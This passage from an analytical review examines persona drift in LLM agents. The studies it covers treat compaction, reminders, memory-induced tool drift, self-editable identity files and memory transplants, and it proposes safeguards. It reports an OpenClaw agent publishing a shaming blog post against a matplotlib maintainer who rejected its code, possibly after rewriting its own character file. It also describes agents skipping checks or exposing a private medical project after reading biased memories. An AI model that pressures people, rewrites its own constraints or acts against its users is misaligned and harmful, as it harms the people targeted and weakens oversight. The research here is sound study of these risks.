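Ding and colleagues conclude that compaction neither resets drift nor amplifies it, even though it replaces much of the earlier conversation with a summary. Across 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 from before a compaction to after it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.074 to +0.019. They had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 of zero as negligible.

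The data rule out a complete reset on average but are less conclusive about a partial one. The average gap in these sessions was only 0.165, so a fall of 0.074 would remove almost half of it and still count as negligible. The timing of the measurements could also hide a brief recovery. In the session used to compare models, the copy after each compaction was taken 100 steps later, and two of the models had first shifted within 25 steps.

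A persona like Paul's would instead risk losing details that he has improvised. His description can survive compaction if the scaffold keeps it outside the conversation, but the improvised details would survive only if the summary includes them. A questionnaire about favourite programming languages cannot detect that loss.

The results seem to contradict those of Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed near the Assistant while coding. Ding and colleagues point to their much longer sessions as the reason, but length can't fully explain the difference if the shift appears within 25 steps. The studies also took their measurements at different moments. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while a model was answering questions about code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with a personal question. If the latest message largely determines where a model is on the axis, a model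 could stay near the Assistant while coding and move away only when someone asks about its tastes.

It is also unclear whether the two measures track the same thing. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis after a coding session. Its activations returned towards the default, but its answers scored slightly lower than before. They tried only one layer and a few strengths, so a better-tuned intervention might have worked.

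### How much the sessions really changed

The measured shift depends heavily on which model judges it. When Ding and colleagues had judges from five model families score the answers from the 57 sessions, the average gap ranged from −0.116 with a GPT judge to +0.166 with the original Claude judge. The combined estimate was 0.037, about 1 per cent of the scale. With only the Claude and GPT judges combined, the result was indistinguishable from zero. We therefore can't be confident that Claude Sonnet 5 drifted on average.

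The evidence for the larger shifts is stronger. In the single session, the average gap across 19 models at one late point was 0.32 with both a GPT-5 judge and the Claude judge. When Ding and colleagues retested Haiku 4.5 at that point with 250 answers, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.82 with the two judges. Qwen3-32B, an open model, shifted in all 57 sessions, with an average gap of 0.47 using a different judge.

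Newer models also vary widely in how much their manner changes. In tests on ten sessions in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest for any model in the study, while GPT-6 Astra's was 0.01. Both had much the same history, so a large part of the stability must come from the model.

In a test that needed no judge, Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. The four Anthropic models broke this rule more often after the real session than after filler, and Sonnet 4.5's answers were typically about seven times as long. This is good evidence of a change in manner, at least in those models. Newer models often followed strict formats almost perfectly.

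Replacing an agent's session with a shuffled version, or with someone else's session, produced nearly the same shift, but replacing it with meaningless text did not. So real agentic work in general seems to change how a model answers, and we can infer little from the shift about a particular agent's history. If two agents both become more opinionated after any stretch of coding, the experience has changed them without making either more distinctive.

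The agents' answers to questions such as "Who are you?" and "Are you a person?" also stayed close to the top score with both the session and the filler. Their way of speaking and the preferences they claimed did change. This is almost the reverse of Paul's case, in which an agent could converse normally while calling itself Claude. But the agents in the coding sessions had not been assigned another name, so their steady answers don't show that an assigned identity would be as stable.

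### What a short reminder does

Ding and colleagues largely reversed the shift by inserting a reminder of about 78 tokens once into the conversation. The reminder tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user, and gives a bare command as an example reply. Scores rose almost to the maximum on nearly every model tested.

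But the reminder nearly gives the model the answers. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally disclaim a favourite kind of code. Opus 4.1 is the clearest example, scoring 0.88 with filler and 2.77 with the session and the reminder. It did not have this manner in the control condition, so the reminder must have imposed it rather than restored it.

Ding and colleagues also tested placebos, which had the same arrangement of messages but dealt with something unrelated. The averages come from ten sessions run on Sonnet 5:

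| Text inserted into the conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Short headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Summaries as numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The 78-token reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions twice, without the example | 2.99 |

A brief exchange about converting kilometres into metres produced about a third of the reminder's improvement, apparently because any fresh, disciplined exchange makes the next answer more restrained. The rest came from the reminder's content. In a separate test of output formats that the reminder had not mentioned, the unit conversions helped about as much as the reminder did. The model answered correctly 89.4 per cent of the time after the conversions, 90.2 per cent after the reminder and 82.1 per cent with neither. Ding and colleagues reasonably describe the reminder as a general reset rather than a specific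 cure for drift.

Its effect lasted. Sonnet 4.5 still gave top-scoring answers after 20 further turns, and Sonnet 5 still scored near the top after about 100 messages. The effect of a reminder of the session's original goal had faded by then.

On four Anthropic models, the reminder worked slightly better as a recent exchange than identity text did in the system prompt (3.00 versus 2.57 for Sonnet 4.5). This is encouraging for scaffolds such as SemaClaw that restate a persona in an ordinary message, but the recent exchange was closer to the question and included the example, so we can't tell which difference helped.

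### Restating the persona or training a model to keep it

A long-running agent with its own character would need reminders of it. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of digital twins, which are characters modelled on real users. Every ten turns, a model rewrites a persona anchor that covers the character's identity, speaking style, values, limits on behaviour and recent commitments. The scaffold then gives the model this anchor and the recent conversation, without the older dialogue.

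Lin and colleagues tested the method on eight fictional roles over 100 turns. A language model rated how well the agent stayed in character on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.88 with a fixed persona prompt and 4.72 with the refreshed anchor. Scores for style rose from 3.47 to 4.38, and scores for the character's knowledge from 3.48 to 4.33.

The fixed prompt came with the full conversation, while the refreshed anchor came with only the recent part. The gain could come from restating the persona, from removing old dialogue that competes with it, or from both. Testing a fixed prompt with the same short history would help separate these effects. If it did almost as well, a developer could skip the rewriting and avoid the risk that the persona changes a little with each new summary.

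Results were less consistent in Werewolf, a game of accusation and bluffing. Seven agents with assigned Big Five traits played for 100 turns, and Lin and colleagues measured how far their traits moved from the targets. Refreshing reduced the average deviation from 0.036 to 0.008 for GPT-4o mini, and by smaller amounts for two other models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the deviation rose slightly, from 0.013 to 0.015. Refreshing the anchor may help little if a model already holds its persona well.

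Reminders can also fail. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models play a patient in therapy, a student and a conversation partner. They reminded the models of their assigned role before every reply and still found frequent contradictions. For example, a model playing a depressed patient may become cheerful after a single exchange. They suggest that training for helpfulness makes models too cheerful for such roles, which would mean that the simulated patient is moving towards the model's default persona.

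Their remedy is to train the model to stick to the persona in its prompt. A second model judges each reply, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce replies that receive a high score. The simplest of their three measures is

consistency with the prompt = (1/T) × Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

P is the persona prompt, rₜ is the reply at turn t, and T is the number of replies. J is 1 if the judge finds the reply consistent with the prompt and 0 otherwise. If eight of ten replies pass, the score is 0.8.

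A second measure compares each reply with every earlier one and counts any conflict as a failure. This can catch a character contradicting an improvised detail absent from the prompt. The third uses questions about the persona to check whether the answers suggested by the dialogue so far still match those in the prompt.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that training reduced inconsistency by more than 55 per cent. In the example above, that would cut failures from two replies in ten to fewer than one in ten. Training makes the model better at using persona text, so the scaffold still has to supply that text. Lin and colleagues object that this approach needs costly training for each persona, whereas a developer can add a refreshed anchor to a model already in use, including one whose weights are not public.

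The two improvements are not directly comparable, because one is a rise on a five-point scale for fictional roles and the other is a fall in contradictions by simulated people. Both rely on language models as judges, which is riskier in training, where a model learns whatever the judge rewards. Abdulhai and colleagues checked their measures against human ratings, but a reply can still avoid contradicting a persona by revealing almost nothing about it. The measure of consistency with the prompt could also penalise believable change. A patient who gradually recovers over months of therapy would contradict the original description as much as one cured in a single turn.

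## False, biased and self-edited memories

Reminding a model of its persona text, or training it to follow that text, helps only while the text still describes the character the developer wanted. The memory that preserves a persona can also change it, even if every record is true.

Isabella Rodriguez, for example, said in an interview that she was interested in English literature and had also been exploring ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community. Park and colleagues trace her interest in literature to other agents' ideas for her party, which included a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event.

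Instruction tuning may explain why Isabella accepted the reading session, but her acceptance mattered later only because the scaffold saved the conversation and retrieved it when the interviewer mentioned literature. With a less agreeable model, the same scaffold would have saved a refusal, and Isabella might have later told people that she disliked Shakespeare.

Her answer in the interview may also have been politeness, because the question invited a yes. An interviewer could test this by asking her about a subject nobody had raised with her, such as astronomy. If she were just as keen on that, the model's agreeableness would be enough to explain her answer. If she were keen only on literature, and lost interest once the scaffold withheld the conversations about the party, memory would explain it. Park and colleagues report neither comparison.

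### Private habits and professional decisions

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, compared behaviour with and without particular memories. When an agent uses software, the model has to choose values for the software's settings. They tested whether memories of a user's private life affect these values in professional tasks where the memories are irrelevant. In one example, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check of the data when merging a large product catalogue into a live system.

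They wrote 105 such tasks, three for each combination of five personal traits, such as impatience or thrift, and seven professional fields. Each model did every task five times without memories, five times with neutral memories and five times with biased ones. The neutral memories were mundane episodes from private life with the same format, length and level of detail as the biased ones. The runs with neutral memories therefore show how much the settings change merely because some memory is present, or by chance between runs.

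For each task, a rule-based program looked at the critical settings, those that affect performance, safety, security or compliance with regulations. It counted how many had moved from their value without memory to a worse one:

degradation rate = settings that got worse / all critical settings

drift = degradation rate with biased memories − degradation rate with neutral memories

If a task has four critical settings, and biased memories make three of them worse while neutral memories affect none, the drift is 0.75.

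All eight models drifted, and their degradation rates rose from 0.05–0.12 with neutral memories to 0.38–0.83 with biased ones. Even a small share of biased memories among neutral ones could produce nearly the full effect.

These rates do not measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use. Dabas and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 revise each task over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, so the benchmark is a worst case. Some of the drift may also come from words, such as "quick", that appeared in both the memories and the settings. When Dabas and colleagues gave each task memories written for another task with the same trait, and made sure the wording did not overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85 per cent of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41 per cent. Shared wording therefore explains more than half of the drift in GPT-5.4, but not all of it in either model.

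Dabas and colleagues also scanned the definitions of 6,062 real tools and flagged 608 as vulnerable. They then tried to induce drift in samples of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one simulated case, memories of a user's relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a medical software project public when it should have been private.

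An agent that skips checks after reading memories of an impatient user may have become impatient itself, or it may be guessing what the user would want. Dabas and colleagues found that biased memories shift the activations of Llama 3.3 70B in the same direction as an explicit instruction to show the trait in every tool call. This doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because a model could respond to that instruction for either reason. Attributing the same memories to a stranger would help to separate them, since an agent that still skipped checks could hardly be trying to please its user.

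### Facts about the user and the course of reasoning

A memory can also affect how a model reaches an answer. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 422 questions on topics such as careers, ethics and money. The questions have no single right answer and do not depend on who is asking. A model answered each question first on its own and then with a sentence about the user placed before it, such as one giving the user's age, occupation or disability. Another model assigned each step of the written reasoning to one of 11 value categories, such as preventing harm or getting a task done.

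Fang and colleagues then compared the two sequences of categories using two measures. One, dynamic time warping, finds the alignment with the fewest mismatches that keeps both sequences in order, then divides the number of mismatches by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose a model's reasoning steps are protective, protective, practical without the added sentence, and personal, protective, practical with it. One pair doesn't match, so the score is 1/3. The alignment can pair one step with several, so the score doesn't rise if the model spends five steps on safety instead of two. The other measure can detect that difference because it also compares how often each category appears.

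Two controls check that the scores respond to meaning. Prefixes of filler words, spaces or punctuation raised the first measure by 11.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.0 per cent for Qwen3-4B, but neither increase was statistically significant. Major life events such as bereavement or serious illness raised it by 77.8 and 23.2 per cent. Facts about the user had effects between those of the two controls, and all ten kinds of fact produced significant drift in all four models. On the second measure, the effects were 0.75 to 0.98 standard deviations for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 to 0.90 for Sonnet 4.6, but 0.35 to 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1. Fang and colleagues call the effects medium to large, but by the usual convention, in which 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium, those for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 are small to medium.

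The study also lacks a control like the neutral memories of Dabas and colleagues. A row of full stops has no meaning, so some of the drift might occur with any meaningful sentence before the question, even an irrelevant one. The experimenters put each fact directly before the question, whereas a real memory system would have to store and retrieve it.

Both studies measure behaviour and don't measure persona directly. The memories they use describe the user, and neither study checks whether the agent still speaks and makes choices like an assigned character, or still identifies itself as that character.

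### What a false past would do

No study appears to have planted false memories in an agent's own past and then measured its traits. Wang and colleagues came closest when they announced new life events to their personas, but these events did not contradict anything the personas remembered. The researchers did not test whether a persona would resist an announcement that contradicted its memories.

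An experiment could give some copies of John Lin a record of the false quarrel with Sam Moore, some a record of an uneventful chat of the same length, and some no new record. Each copy would then meet a stranger, a rude customer and Sam. If the copies with the false memory were cold only to Sam, the memory would have changed John's knowledge and one relationship. If they were also less patient with the stranger, it would have changed a trait.

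The experimenter should then delete the false record and repeat the meetings. By then John may have reflected on the quarrel and concluded that he is slow to forgive. That conclusion is a separate entry in his memory, so it would survive the deletion, and his summary description might include it. A false memory could therefore have lasting effects even if somebody removed it.

### Files that invite the agent to edit them

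A false record in a memory stream reaches the prompt only when it is selected over other memories. An identity file is always in the prompt, so one new sentence in it can affect everything the agent does from then on, including its next edit of the file.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts from February 2026, Scott Shambaugh quotes the default SOUL.md, the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's character. It includes the words "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it."

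Smallville and the desert simulation of Ng and colleagues both preserve an agent's original description, whatever the agent later concludes about itself. An OpenClaw agent can overwrite its only description, and once a line is gone, nothing in the file prompts the agent to restore it. Suppose an agent revises its file every day, and each revision has a 2 per cent chance of deleting its instruction to be patient. The chance that the instruction remains after 60 days is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent.

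Whether agents revise themselves that often, and in which direction, is a separate question. Some of the ruthless characters in the desert simulation became more considerate of others. The agent that Shambaugh encountered was not at all considerate, and he raises the possibility in his posts that it had edited its own character.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps to maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. As Willison (2026) recounts, an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun to propose a small performance improvement to the library, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The project requires a human to be involved in new code, and he and his colleagues had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh considers the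 post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published an apology.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days after the attack and described the agent as a social experiment. According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not instructed it to attack him and had not read the post beforehand. The statement also says they "did tell it what to say", but in the surrounding sentences they deny directing the agent, so the word "not" is probably missing. After the agent reported the negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally.

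The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, not to stand down if it is right, and not to let humans or AI intimidate it. It gives "Don't be an asshole" as the only real rule. Several lines differ from the default file, which, in Shambaugh's quotation, instructs the agent to be genuinely helpful and to have opinions. The agent also published a copy, which matches the operator's except that it lacks the last several lines.

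If the operator is telling the truth, the published file shows what the description said when the operator released it. It doesn't show who wrote the combative lines or when. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but he received only one version. The operator told him that they did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed, and added that early on the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

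Some clues suggest that the operator was the author. "Your a scientific programming God" and "ammendment," in the line on free speech, contain spelling mistakes more typical of a person than of a language model. The file also includes an instruction to inform the user of any change. If the agent had followed it, the operator would have been told about the agent's edits, although someone who paid so little attention could have missed the message. But many of the lines read like a model's prose, and the default file includes an invitation to revise it. The agent cannot settle the matter. It wrote of its description, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

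Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human was only pretending to be an agent at 5 per cent. He thinks it most likely that the operator supplied several combative lines and the agent edited and added others. He found that the agent was active for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. This supports his view that the agent was running by itself at the time, but it doesn't show who wrote a file that may have existed for weeks.

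Whether MJ Rathbun's persona drifted depends on who wrote the published version of the file. If the operator wrote it, the persona did not drift. The agent behaved much as its description would lead us to expect, and the description was a bad one. If the agent gradually rewrote a milder file, the persona changed through the text that was supposed to preserve it.

The claim that the file caused the attack is also an inference. Shambaugh finds it easy to see how such "core truths" would lead to an angry post, and he may well be right. But the operator switched the agent between models from several companies, so its behaviour could have changed without any edit to the file. An experiment could reject the same code from many copies of the agent, some with the default file, some with the published file, and some with the published file minus its combative lines. Comparing their responses would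 show how much the file mattered, and running each version on several models would show how much depended on the model.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Outsiders, as well as the agent and its owner, can initiate changes to a persona. Earlier research cited by Dabas and colleagues has shown that outsiders can plant false content or instructions in an agent's memory.

The simplest protection is to make the identity file read-only, so that only the owner can change it. This would have prevented MJ Rathbun from rewriting its own file, but it would not have helped if the file was combative to begin with. It would also make agents moderately less adaptable. The agents in Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* install tools, fix bugs and document what they learn, none of which requires changing SOUL.md. But an agent with a locked file would need the owner's help to make a lasting change to its character,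 even after repeated feedback that it is too blunt. A scaffold could let the agent propose edits for the owner to approve, but an owner who answers "you respond, dont ask me" would probably approve them without reading them.

Locking the file also doesn't fully protect the persona, which can change without any edit to the file. Isabella's interests changed though nobody edited her opening paragraph, and Dabas and colleagues' agents drifted because of memories alone.

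For such changes, it helps to record the source of each memory, including who said it, when, and whether the agent observed or inferred it. Isabella's scaffold could then distinguish an interest in her original description from one that another agent had suggested. If a record turned out to be false, the scaffold could use the pointers in later reflections to find and delete the reflections that depended on it. An edit history for SOUL.md would do the same for an identity file, and would have provided much of the answer to Shambaugh's question. Keeping such records barely reduces adaptability, because they don't prevent any change.

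They only prevent drift if the model uses them, though. Dabas and colleagues report that memory systems often strip the personal context from a preference when they save it, so that a remark about holidays becomes a general rule. But in their main test, each memory stated its context in full and the models still drifted. A scaffold could go further and give less weight to anything that came from other people. An agent like Isabella would then be harder to persuade to take an interest in Shakespeare, but also less able to pick up a new interest from a friend, as people often do.

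The most direct safeguard is to check a memory's influence before acting on it. An agent could make an important decision with and without the memory, and stop if the results differ for no good reason. This requires at least one more model call, and someone or something has to judge what counts as a good reason. Dabas and colleagues tested prompts that warn the model and filters that remove irrelevant memories, and concluded that neither was a complete solution.

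Relevance is harder to judge for a persona than for a catalogue merge. John's memory of the customer who thanked him is irrelevant to how he should spend a free afternoon, but if it leads him to visit her, he is acting in character. A strict filter would remove the memory and with it part of what distinguishes him from other helpful shopkeepers, while a lenient one would let through the false memory of a quarrel with Sam, which is highly relevant whenever the two men meet.

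Training could make a model less sensitive to irrelevant memories. Fang and colleagues tried two methods that both reduced drift, with side effects on ability, helpfulness and instruction following that varied with the model and the reward. One method rewards the model for matching a reference sequence of reasoning no matter which fact about the user comes before the question. That suits an assistant that should give everyone equally good advice, but if the method were extended to facts about the agent itself, it could teach John and Isabella to reason alike.

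## Swapping personas, memories and models between agents

Most of the experiments so far removed, changed or added text within a single agent. Moving text from one agent to another, such as giving Isabella's memories to John Lin, shows whether an agent follows its persona or its memories when they conflict.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) carried out transplants of this kind in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. In their world, 50 agents with no set goals communicate through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. Each agent has a fixed persona prompt and a memory that it writes itself, and all run on the same model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The researchers ran this world ten times from identical starting conditions. At eleven points over 65 hours, they saved every agent's complete state so they could test copies outside the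 world without disturbing it.

The transplant experiments used another world with a 51st agent that had a strongly authoritarian persona. This agent was always the donor, and twenty of the ordinary agents were the recipients. In a memory transplant, the recipient kept its persona prompt and received the donor's memories. In a persona transplant, the recipient kept its memories and received the donor's persona prompt.

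### How far the recipients moved

Each copy completed a set of 40 tasks, which gave 105 measures of its personality and behaviour. Alisch and colleagues standardised the measures and calculated how far each agent was from the average ordinary agent. Written out, the distance is

distance = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₀₅²) / R

where zᵢ is the agent's difference from the average on measure i, in standard deviations, and R is the farthest that the unaltered donor got from the average at any checkpoint. The average agent is therefore at 0 and the donor's most extreme checkpoint at 1. The table gives the average distances and the share of the gap between ordinary agents and the donor that each combination covers.

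| Persona prompt | Memories | Distance | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 | 0% |
| Ordinary | Donor's | 0.604 | 59% |
| Donor's | Ordinary | 0.567 | 53% |
| Donor's | Donor's | 0.898 | 100% |

For the memory transplant, the share is (0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187), or 59 per cent. Alisch and colleagues describe both transplants as moving the recipient about 60 per cent of the way. Memories had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the average difference was only 0.037 (p = 0.022). This is fairly good evidence that neither text had a much larger effect than the other with this donor, and weak evidence that memories matter more.

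Distance from the average doesn't show direction, so a recipient at 0.604 could in principle have become unusual in a way unrelated to the donor. A plot of the two main dimensions of the scores does place the recipients between the ordinary agents and the donor, but two dimensions show only part of the variation in 105 measures.

### Why the effects add up to more than 100 per cent

The two shares sum to 112 per cent, so they can't be parts of a whole. One reason is that the authoritarian persona wrote the authoritarian memories. An agent prompted to value obedience will probably notice disobedience more often than other agents do, and describe it with disapproval. Its notes then repeat much of its prompt, so an agent given either one takes on some of the same character. The profiles of fictional characters similarly overlapped with the memories that experimenters deleted.

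The total can also exceed 100 per cent because of the way distances combine. Suppose there were only two measures, and the donor's persona shifted one by 3 units while its memories shifted the other by 4. The donor would be √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from the average. The persona alone would cover 60 per cent of that distance and the memories alone 80 per cent, even though their effects don't overlap. A total above 100 per cent is therefore not proof of overlap. The way the agents wrote their memories is better evidence.

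The effect of a text also depends on the other text it appears with. Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian donor's memories covers 59 per cent of the gap. Replacing the donor's own memories with ordinary ones reduces its distance from 0.898 to 0.567, which closes only 47 per cent of the same gap.

An experimenter could try to separate the events from the persona's account of them by having an agent with an ordinary persona read everything the authoritarian agent sent and received, then write its own notes. If those notes changed the recipients as much as the authoritarian agent's own notes did, the effect would come from the events. If they changed the recipients much less, most of the effect would come from how the authoritarian agent describes events, and transplanting its notes would be closer to transplanting its persona.

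The results may not apply to less extreme characters. The authoritarian agent scored about 14 standard deviations outside the ordinary population. John and Isabella are both friendly business owners, and exchanging their memories might change their scores by less than chance variation. Results also varied more when the persona was fixed and the ordinary memories differed (a standard deviation of 0.075) than when the memories were fixed and the ordinary personas differed (0.043). Alisch and colleagues infer that an agent's memory matters more than its persona. That holds for these twenty agents, but perhaps only because their personas were similar.

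### Restarting a world with exchanged memories

Alisch and colleagues also swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents, kept each agent's persona prompt the same, and restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state. They compared the next 24 hours with a restart without the swap.

The first exchange swapped the memories and history of the authoritarian agent and an ordinary one. The authoritarian agent had stopped communicating before the end of the original run, and it took no actions after the unchanged restart. The ordinary agent took 49 actions in the unchanged restart but none with the authoritarian agent's memories and history. Each agent wrote down its thoughts before acting or stopping. On all 45 turns, the recipient's thoughts shared more distinctive vocabulary with the donor's than with its own in the unchanged restart. In the other direction, the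 authoritarian agent took four actions with the ordinary agent's memories and history.

An agent's silence is weak evidence of its character, though, because a model that reads a long record of doing nothing may just continue the pattern. OpenClaw agents did this when they answered a greeting with another heartbeat acknowledgement.

The swap between two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, is more informative. With Leonard's memories and history, Jacquelynn's account sent 1,148 messages to other agents, compared with 53 in the unchanged restart. Thirty-seven per cent went to Leonard's regular partners and 10 per cent to her own, who had previously received all her messages. Mary Taylor, Leonard's closest contact, had sent his account 574 messages in the unchanged restart. After the swap, she stopped writing to it and began writing to Jacquelynn's account instead, 30 times in all.

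The researchers then exchanged the same two agents' persona prompts and left their memories and histories in place. They scored each change from 0, if the agent behaved as it had in the unchanged restart, to 1, if it behaved like the donor:

| Behaviour | Memories and history exchanged | Persona prompts exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Direct messages or public posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Wording of thoughts before acting | 0.59 | −0.9 |
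| Traits expressed | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Exchanging the prompts changed how active the agents were, but not the traits they expressed. The agents' past therefore outweighed their prompts by much more than in the tests on saved copies, where the two transplants had nearly equal effects. The most likely explanation is that the live exchange included the conversation history, while the tests on copies did not. An agent with Leonard's history sees many of Leonard's own messages, and its next message will tend to resemble them. Restarting an agent with his saved memories and an empty conversation would show how much the memories alone affect its traits. The persona column also comes from only two agents, and the memory column from four.

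The live exchange covers manner of speaking, traits and choices, but not first-person identity. Jacquelynn's account wrote to Leonard's friends, and the study didn't test whether the agent would have introduced itself as Leonard or as Jacquelynn.

Like the Smallville ablation, the study can't show what the underlying model contributed, because donor and recipient always ran on the same model. The percentages therefore reflect only the differences between the agents.

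### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) also varied the model. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. One agent had OpenClaw's default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of the other twelve differed from it in one respect. Four had a different SOUL.md, four ran on a different model, and four had extra rules in AGENTS.md that set how freely they could act and whether they should use their memory.

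The default agent wrote 92 words on average per post or comment. The other averages were:

| What differed | Average words per post or comment |
|---|---|
| Personality file | Oracle 9, Mirror 84, Contrarian 122, Explainer 261 |
| Model | GPT 5.4 96, Qwen 3.6 Plus 144, Claude Sonnet 4.6 191, Claude Opus 4.7 216 |
| Autonomy and memory | Drifter 66, Sentinel 85, Maverick 89, Ghost 93 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file has the strongest influence on behaviour, but that no layer dominates on every measure. The personality files produce the widest range of lengths, but two of them nearly specify the result. Oracle's file contains the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and a ban on questions, and Oracle wrote about a sentence at a time and asked no questions. Explainer's file calls for complete answers, with examples and headings. The results show that the agents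 followed instructions about length for a week, but a file that described Oracle only as calm and perceptive might have had a much smaller effect.

Without Oracle and Explainer, the averages for the personality files and the default agent range from 84 to 122 words, much narrower than the range of 92 to 216 across models. Contrarian is a more convincing case. Its file includes an instruction to challenge popular opinions, and its posts used phrases of disagreement at about three times the default agent's rate, well above the rate of any agent with a different model.

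Each condition had only one agent, so we don't know how much two agents with identical files would have differed. Each agent ran about 400 times, but these runs belonged to one continuing session and aren't independent. An early joke that was well received could have shaped a week of posts. The instructions that agents received each time they woke also differed slightly between groups. The default agent and those with different personality files were told to engage according to their SOUL.md, while those with a different model were told only to engage with the platform. So the model group didn't get the regular reminder of its persona that the others did, and the comparison between Gemini and the other four models involves a change of instructions as well as a change of model.

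The memory condition is the least reliable. Wilson and colleagues describe wiping the files of the agents without memory, but OpenClaw continued each agent's session across runs and summarised it when it became too long. An agent without memory files could therefore still have had its earlier conversation in its context. Its rules also prohibited writing to memory files, while the checklist shared by all thirteen agents required it to save the time of its last visit in one.

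Ghost, one of the two agents without memory, took part in eleven of Moltbook's communities, more than any other agent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that having no memory kept it from growing attached to a few favourites. But Drifter, the other agent without memory, took part in only five. There was only one agent of each kind, so chance could account for either number.

### The same persona in three stories

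An agent that keeps its persona, memory and model may still act differently when it starts another job. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games with the same structure but different stories. The player investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a fault in a company's computers or a diamond theft in a mansion. Each game has four stages, six locations and four kinds of action (reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving around).

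The experimenters gave ten short personas, such as a methodical learner and a sociable one, to Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran 1,890 sessions. The story had a large effect on what the agents did. For GPT-4o, averaged over all the personas, the shares of actions were:

| Story | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| Computer fault | 58% | 6% | 7% |
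| Diamond theft | 39% | 18% | 19% |

Wang and colleagues compared the influence of story and persona using η², the share of a measure's total variation that lies between group averages. η² for story would be 1 if the amount of reading differed between stories but was the same in every session within a story. Story explained 5 to 31 times as much variation as persona for reading, talking and testing. Moving was an exception on Llama, where persona explained slightly more than story (0.25 against 0.21).

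Wang and colleagues argue that models learn stereotypes about each setting during training, such as that doctors talk to patients and technicians read logs. In the disease game, however, GPT-4o agents that talked more were less likely to succeed. The bias persisted when the experimenters replaced the action names with meaningless codes, although they tested this in only 21 sessions.

A persona can keep its character even when its behaviour changes between settings. A sociable technician reads more logs at work than at a party, but she is still the person in the office most likely to ask a colleague. Her differences from other people in the same situation should persist. Wang and colleagues measure this with the Behavioral Consistency Index. For each story, they calculate how a persona differs from the average of the ten personas on 16 features of behaviour. They then correlate these differences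 between each pair of stories and average the three correlations. A persona that differs from the average in the same way in every story scores close to 1.

By this measure, only some personas carried over. The sociable persona scored 0.80 on Llama but only 0.22 on GPT-4o. The one that favoured big-picture thinking had a negative average across the models. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one story identified them correctly in another story 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Within a single story, though, the personas could raise the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

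Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between personas to concrete wording. The sociable persona prefers learning through "conversation and discussion", which corresponds to the action of talking. When they rewrote this in abstract terms, the persona's consistency on GPT-4o fell from 0.22 to 0.01. But the new wording, "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", is also much harder to understand. A plain sentence saying that the character likes company would be a fairer comparison. They report a similar drop for a second persona, from 0.86 to 0.37, but it had scored about zero on GPT-4o in the main experiment, and they don't explain why it started so much higher here.

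The agents in these games had almost no memory of earlier stages, because the scaffold cleared their context after each one and carried over only the previous answer. A record of many friendly conversations might help a sociable agent stay sociable when faced with a broken server, or it might just give the model another story to follow. All three models are now old, and newer ones may follow a persona more closely.

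### Questionnaires and what agents do

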